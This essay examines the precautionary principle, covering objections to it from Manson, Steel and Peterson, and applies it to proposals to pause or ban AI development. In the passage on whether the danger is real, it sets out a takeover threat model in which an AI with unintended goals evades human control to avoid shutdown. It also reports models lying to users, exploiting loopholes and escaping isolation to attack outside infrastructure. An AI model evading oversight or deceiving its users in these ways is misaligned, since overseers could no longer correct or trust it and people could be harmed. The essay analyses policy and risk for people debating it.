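The next reply is to demand more evidence. If the evidence about warming is much better than the evidence about famine, some stricter knowledge condition will admit only the warming, and the new version will recommend geoengineering. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold, because the standard can be set at whatever level separates the two harms. But if the evidence about both is equally good, no standard separates them, so every version with this damage condition either recommends against its own remedy or recommends nothing. Recommending nothing is consistent, but it leaves a serious threat unanswered because of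 uncertainty, which Steel's constraint was supposed to prevent.

A similar suspicion, that incoherence can recur within Steel's framework, has come up in the debate about synthetic biology. Regulators know very little about the consequences of allowing or restricting synthetic biology, so they may often lack the difference in evidence that Steel's procedure needs. The procedure also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The carbon tax passes only because a loss of 3.5% of world output doesn't count as catastrophic, and it is hard to say how large an economic loss would be comparable to severe harm to millions of people.

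### Peterson's theorem

Even a version that never recommends against its own remedies might conflict with other principles of rational choice. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that every serious version does, although he had earlier helped to defend the precautionary principle against other charges. He started from a rule so weak that he thought no supporter could reject it. Under this rule, a person choosing between two options should take the one less likely to lead to a "fatal" outcome, meaning one bad enough to call for precaution, but only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.

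In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) sets out the axioms that Peterson combined with this rule. Under total order, people can compare any two options, and their preferences never form a cycle. Under dominance, nobody should prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens. Under the Archimedean condition, if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.

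Peterson proved that nobody can accept the rule and all three axioms. Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with numbers that also show where the conflict comes from:

| Value of outcome | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier option | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Safer option | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both options have an expected value of zero, so someone who goes by expected value is indifferent between them. But if an outcome worth −10 is fatal and a difference of ten percentage points is large enough to matter, Peterson's rule requires a preference for the safer option, which is incompatible with indifference. The theorem requires only rankings of likelihood, not numerical probabilities.

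Manson argues that a principle's requirements conflict with each other, whereas Peterson argues that a single requirement conflicts with independent axioms. In the fossil-fuel example, Peterson's rule compares a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance and favours the ban. It doesn't also forbid the ban, because it has already taken the ban's danger into account. Someone can answer Peterson by rejecting an axiom, but that wouldn't answer Manson. Equally, Steel's consistency requirement doesn't answer Peterson.

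Boyer-Kassem rejects the Archimedean condition. He thinks the point of precaution is that some outcomes are so bad that ordinary benefits can't make up for them, and the condition assumes the opposite. Peterson maintained in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could answer every objection. Boyer-Kassem answered in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

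He has two further objections. One is that the theorem assumes a list of possible outcomes, while precaution matters most when people can't draw one up, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. The other is that Peterson's rule looks only at the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose a team can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. One has a 10% chance of killing them through a single accident, and the other has a 4% chance of killing them through each of five different accidents. The rule compares 10% with 4% and favours the second method, although its total risk is 20%. (The percentages are invented, but the structure is Boyer-Kassem's.)

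In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) avoids much of this by proving a more general theorem. He replies that the list of outcomes can be provisional, and he considers only options with exactly one catastrophic outcome each. He also drops total order and dominance. Instead of preferences, he uses judgements about which options are acceptable, and two options can both be acceptable because nobody can compare them. He weakens the Archimedean condition to require only that, in at least one case, an option is acceptable despite a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe than its alternative. Under the precautionary rule, such an option is never acceptable, which directly contradicts this condition.

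A supporter of the rule can stay consistent by saying that no benefit justifies a substantially greater chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson finds that too implausible to take seriously, since even if an enormous benefit doesn't justify the added risk, a still larger one might. Anyone who agrees with him has to give up the rule, even in Peterson's weak form.

Stewart suggests a two-step replacement for when several probability estimates are reasonable. The first step keeps only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one estimate. The second selects, from those, the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and its probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss from doing nothing is then between 0.1 and 10 units. If a remedy that removes the risk costs 1 unit, both options pass the first step,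 and the second selects the remedy. If it costs 20, it is worse than doing nothing on every estimate, so the first step rules it out. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, putting avoiding catastrophe first and expected value second, so they would choose the remedy at either price.

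## Applying the analysis to a pause in AI development

Clarke applied Manson's and Sunstein's objections to artificial intelligence in 2005. Some people wanted to halt or restrict research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because it might lead to catastrophe, and they typically appealed to the precautionary principle. Clarke argued that versions of the principle that seem strong enough to support major restrictions on future technologies give contradictory advice, while weaker versions avoid the contradiction but don't seem strong enough to support any restrictions.

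Proposals to halt AI development have since become much more detailed, so we can check which version of the principle each one needs.

### What the proposals say

The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) invoke the principle by name in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law which, together with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI. Their damage condition is serious or irreversible harm, here human extinction. Their knowledge condition seems very loose, since their abstract relies on general agreement that "the risk is non-zero". The remedy is regulation, which need not include a pause. But they also favour putting the burden of proof on developers, so that no AI product reaches the market until its developer fully understands its possible harms. Nobody understands current AI that well, so this would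 amount to a pause on new products. They concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that fits Manson's schema easily, though neither its main argument nor the draft treaty's preamble names the precautionary principle. The damage is "the deaths of all people", caused by superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. For the knowledge condition, Scher and colleagues think this is a serious prospect, but argue that even a 10% chance of it would justify a halt. The remedy is a treaty that would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence.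 The halt could last for decades. One condition for lifting it might be a years-long record of researchers solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the much shorter Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Over 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This gives a remedy and two conditions for ending it, but no damage condition. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin,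 2026), lists harms ranging from lost jobs to extinction. The ban applies until scientists agree that the technology is safe, so the knowledge condition holds by default, as it does when Wingspread puts the burden of proof on the proponent. The demand for public support falls outside the schema, since it would keep even a safe technology banned if it lacked that support.

Signatories disagree about whether the statement is a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause requested in a 2023 letter. The text supports both readings, because it would prohibit all development of superintelligence for now but leave any developer who could convince scientists and the public free to proceed.

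### Whether the danger is more than a possibility

If a non-zero risk of catastrophe is enough to justify a pause, Druzin and colleagues are relying on the catastrophe principle, and Manson's argument refutes them, because there is also a non-zero risk that regulating AI will lead to catastrophe. However, the legal authorities they cite require more than a non-zero risk. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and a European court required states to act once they have "serious scientific information" about a possible danger to health. Druzin and colleagues would have a better argument if they used the courts' standard.

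Advocates of a pause usually begin with expert estimates. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These estimates are far above the probability of a bare possibility, such as the existence of Thor. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent measures against risks hundreds of times less likely.

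Sceptics reply that the estimates have no sound basis. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who says that AI's benefits are certain, while there is no consensus that it threatens our existence. They also quote the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, which told California's legislators that fears of runaway machines have "no basis in reality". Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, applies the two conditions explicitly and finds that AI surely meets the damage condition, but doubts that it meets the knowledge condition while experts disagree so strongly.

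The sceptics are right that the risk estimates are weak. Nobody derived them from a record of accidents or a tested model, and people who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it and talk about it. Some of the survey evidence is about possibility rather than likelihood. Druzin and colleagues, for example, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers believed AI could trigger a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

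Still, a bad estimate of a risk doesn't make the risk small, and Steel's favoured knowledge condition needs only a plausible mechanism. The one that Druzin, Scher and their co-authors describe goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals in code, and can't reliably check or choose which goals a system ends up with.
2. A system with an unintended goal has a reason to evade human control, because people might shut it down before it achieves the goal.
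3. A system much more capable than people could succeed, and might then kill them deliberately or as a side effect.

There is good evidence for step 1. Scher and colleagues cite models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. There is some evidence for step 2. The investor Geoff Ralston wrote in *Stop!* (November 2026) that several leading companies had reported models getting around the controls meant to isolate them and successfully attacking outside infrastructure. This shows that models can evade controls, though not that they did so to avoid being shut down. Step 3 is an extrapolation, since nobody has yet observed a system that much more capable than people.

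The danger therefore meets Steel's condition but not the strictest one, which requires a well-understood mechanism. A sceptic who insists on the strictest condition could not get the evidence in time, because the only direct test of step 3 is the catastrophe. Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations made this point about climate change when he said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" in 1991, when the science was less settled.

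The companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reported in September 2026 that Amodei had called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) also discusses commitments from the leaders of OpenAI and other companies. A warning deserves some weight when the people giving it lose money by doing so, but a slowdown that also binds competitors may cost a company little. EconoTimes asks whether this one is a "strategic retreat".

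### The same test for the remedy

A pause has to meet the standard that its advocates apply to AI. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many of these outcomes are well short of catastrophe, such as regulation that produces paperwork instead of safety, but a few are much worse.

**Less careful developers.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The original danger would then return with a different developer. This harm arises through the same mechanism as the one the pause is meant to prevent, so anyone who accepts the case for pausing has to count it. The harm the pause adds depends on who takes the lead. If the risk of extinction was 10% with the old leader and is 15% with the new one (invented figures),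 the pause has added five percentage points.

An international halt blocks most of this route, but Scher and colleagues admit that countries outside the agreement, or secret projects inside it, might continue. Better algorithms would make this easier, since they cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could match a banned run of 10²⁴ operations with about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the treaty requires monitoring. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, although they say that doing so is normally a bad idea.

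**Conflict over enforcement.** The draft treaty's members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that tried to build superintelligence, but they could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. If they attacked the data centres of a nuclear-armed state, it might retaliate. This path to war requires only an attack and a reprisal, unlike Manson's path from emissions cuts to nuclear war, so it is hard to dismiss as a bare possibility. But an AI race could also cause a war. Scher and colleagues warn that AI which undermines nuclear deterrence could give states a reason to strike first.

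Under the treaty, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility, and governments would keep track of researchers through interviews and intelligence work. Bostrom worries that such a system could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first aligned superintelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the treaty meets Steel's consistency requirement, because a smaller risk of permanent tyranny may still be large enough to count against the halt. Their proposal for narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries is a more useful reply, because all three would make the path to tyranny less plausible.

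**Deaths from delay.** About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if everyone's risk of death stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy whenever:

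(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. But it compares launching now with never launching, and a pause is neither. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which the risk falls while people wait. If p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

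Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives no delay if the initial risk is 10%, a delay of about eight months if it is 20%, and about nine years if it is 50%.

The first of these death rates is too high for short delays. In a population of eight billion, a rate of 1/40 means 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Using the real rate increases the best delay for an initial risk of 10% from zero to between four and five years. The model also includes only people alive now, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. When a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that society shouldn't base its decisions on such a view, the reply was that societies usually decide on an even narrower basis. Voters and governments give little weight to people not yet conceived,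 and relatively little to living people in other countries.

A loss of 62 million lives a year would meet most damage conditions. The mechanism is speculative, because it requires superintelligence to arrive soon, remain under control and transform medicine. But people who think superintelligence could overpower humanity can't easily deny that it could cure diseases. Ralston answers that specialized models, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, can save lives without the danger. They can save some lives, but probably not as many as Bostrom hopes for.

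A stricter damage condition will separate the deaths during a temporary pause from the danger of extinction, but a stricter knowledge condition won't. If only permanent catastrophes count, these deaths don't trigger the principle, because the survivors can still build superintelligence later. The deaths are still a reason to keep the pause short.

This defence fails if the pause never ends. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long slump in the field. Bostrom suggests that people might also keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer putting off getting into cold water. A permanent halt would also give up whatever protection superintelligence could offer against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Munthe notes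 that precaution becomes especially complex when a risky technology is also a possible safeguard, as nuclear power is against climate change.

### Three kinds of halt

The table applies one version of the principle to three kinds of halt. The damage condition is human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting catastrophe, such as nuclear war or permanent tyranny. The knowledge condition is a plausible mechanism with evidence for at least some of the steps. The last column describes a suspension that ends on a fixed date, or sooner if developers meet stated safety conditions, unless the parties agree to renew it.

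| Does the harm count against the halt? | Long unilateral halt | Verified international halt with no end date | Verified international suspension, conditional and reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful developers gain the lead | Yes, once a rival catches up | Only through secret projects or non-members | Less than for an open-ended halt, since cheats have less time |
| Conflict over enforcement | No | Yes, if members would attack a nuclear power | No, if penalties stop at sanctions |
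| Concentrated power | Not if a company acts alone | Possibly, since the powers may last for decades | Less, since the powers lapse |
| Deaths from delay | No, since rivals continue | Only if the halt becomes permanent | No, though they are still a cost |
| Verdict | Fails | Depends on enforcement and safeguards | Passes, if the parties comply |

A short unilateral halt does better than a long one. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads in AI currently last only a few months, so such a halt can't add much safety.

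The reversible suspension could reach its deadline before people agree whether AI is safe. A ban that continues by default could then become permanent, but letting development resume by default would bring back the danger. The version of the principle in the table would recommend renewal for as long as the danger still met both conditions, so a series of short suspensions could turn into the open-ended halt. Clear safety criteria would help, but Bostrom doubts that regulators could make them precise enough.

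Under Steel's efficiency requirement, the timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good once developers have a system that is nearly ready to deploy, because researchers could then study that system directly. If so, a few months or years at that stage might be enough, and pausing now would be wasteful. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so a late pause might come too late. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. The choice between an early and a late pause depends mainly on whether there will be a clear warning, which nobody knows.

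### Whether Clarke's dilemma survives

Clarke's dilemma defeats the argument from a non-zero risk, but not every argument for a pause. The version of the precautionary principle in the table is much weaker than the catastrophe principle, yet it still supports a major restriction, the suspension of the largest training runs. The dilemma leaves out versions of intermediate strength, and decision makers can use Steel's consistency requirement to look for them.

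The same dilemma arises for an open-ended halt that members would enforce by attacking a nuclear power. Some evidence supports both the mechanism for an AI takeover and the mechanism for a war over enforcement, but the last step of each is untested. A knowledge condition strict enough to exclude the war might well exclude the takeover too, while a looser one would admit the war as a reason against the halt. Comparing the probabilities could break the tie, but that gives up the idea that precaution can do without them. Gardiner's restricted maximin rule doesn't help, since it applies only when people care little about the gains they give up, and Bostrom argues that those gains are enormous.

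Limiting enforcement to sanctions avoids this problem but makes it easier for a determined government to leave the agreement and take the lead. The reversible suspension therefore passes only if the main powers want it. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Political support has grown since then. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls from world leaders at the United Nations that September to rein in the race to superintelligence, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported growing pressure in November. But it is much harder for a government to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres than to call for restraint.
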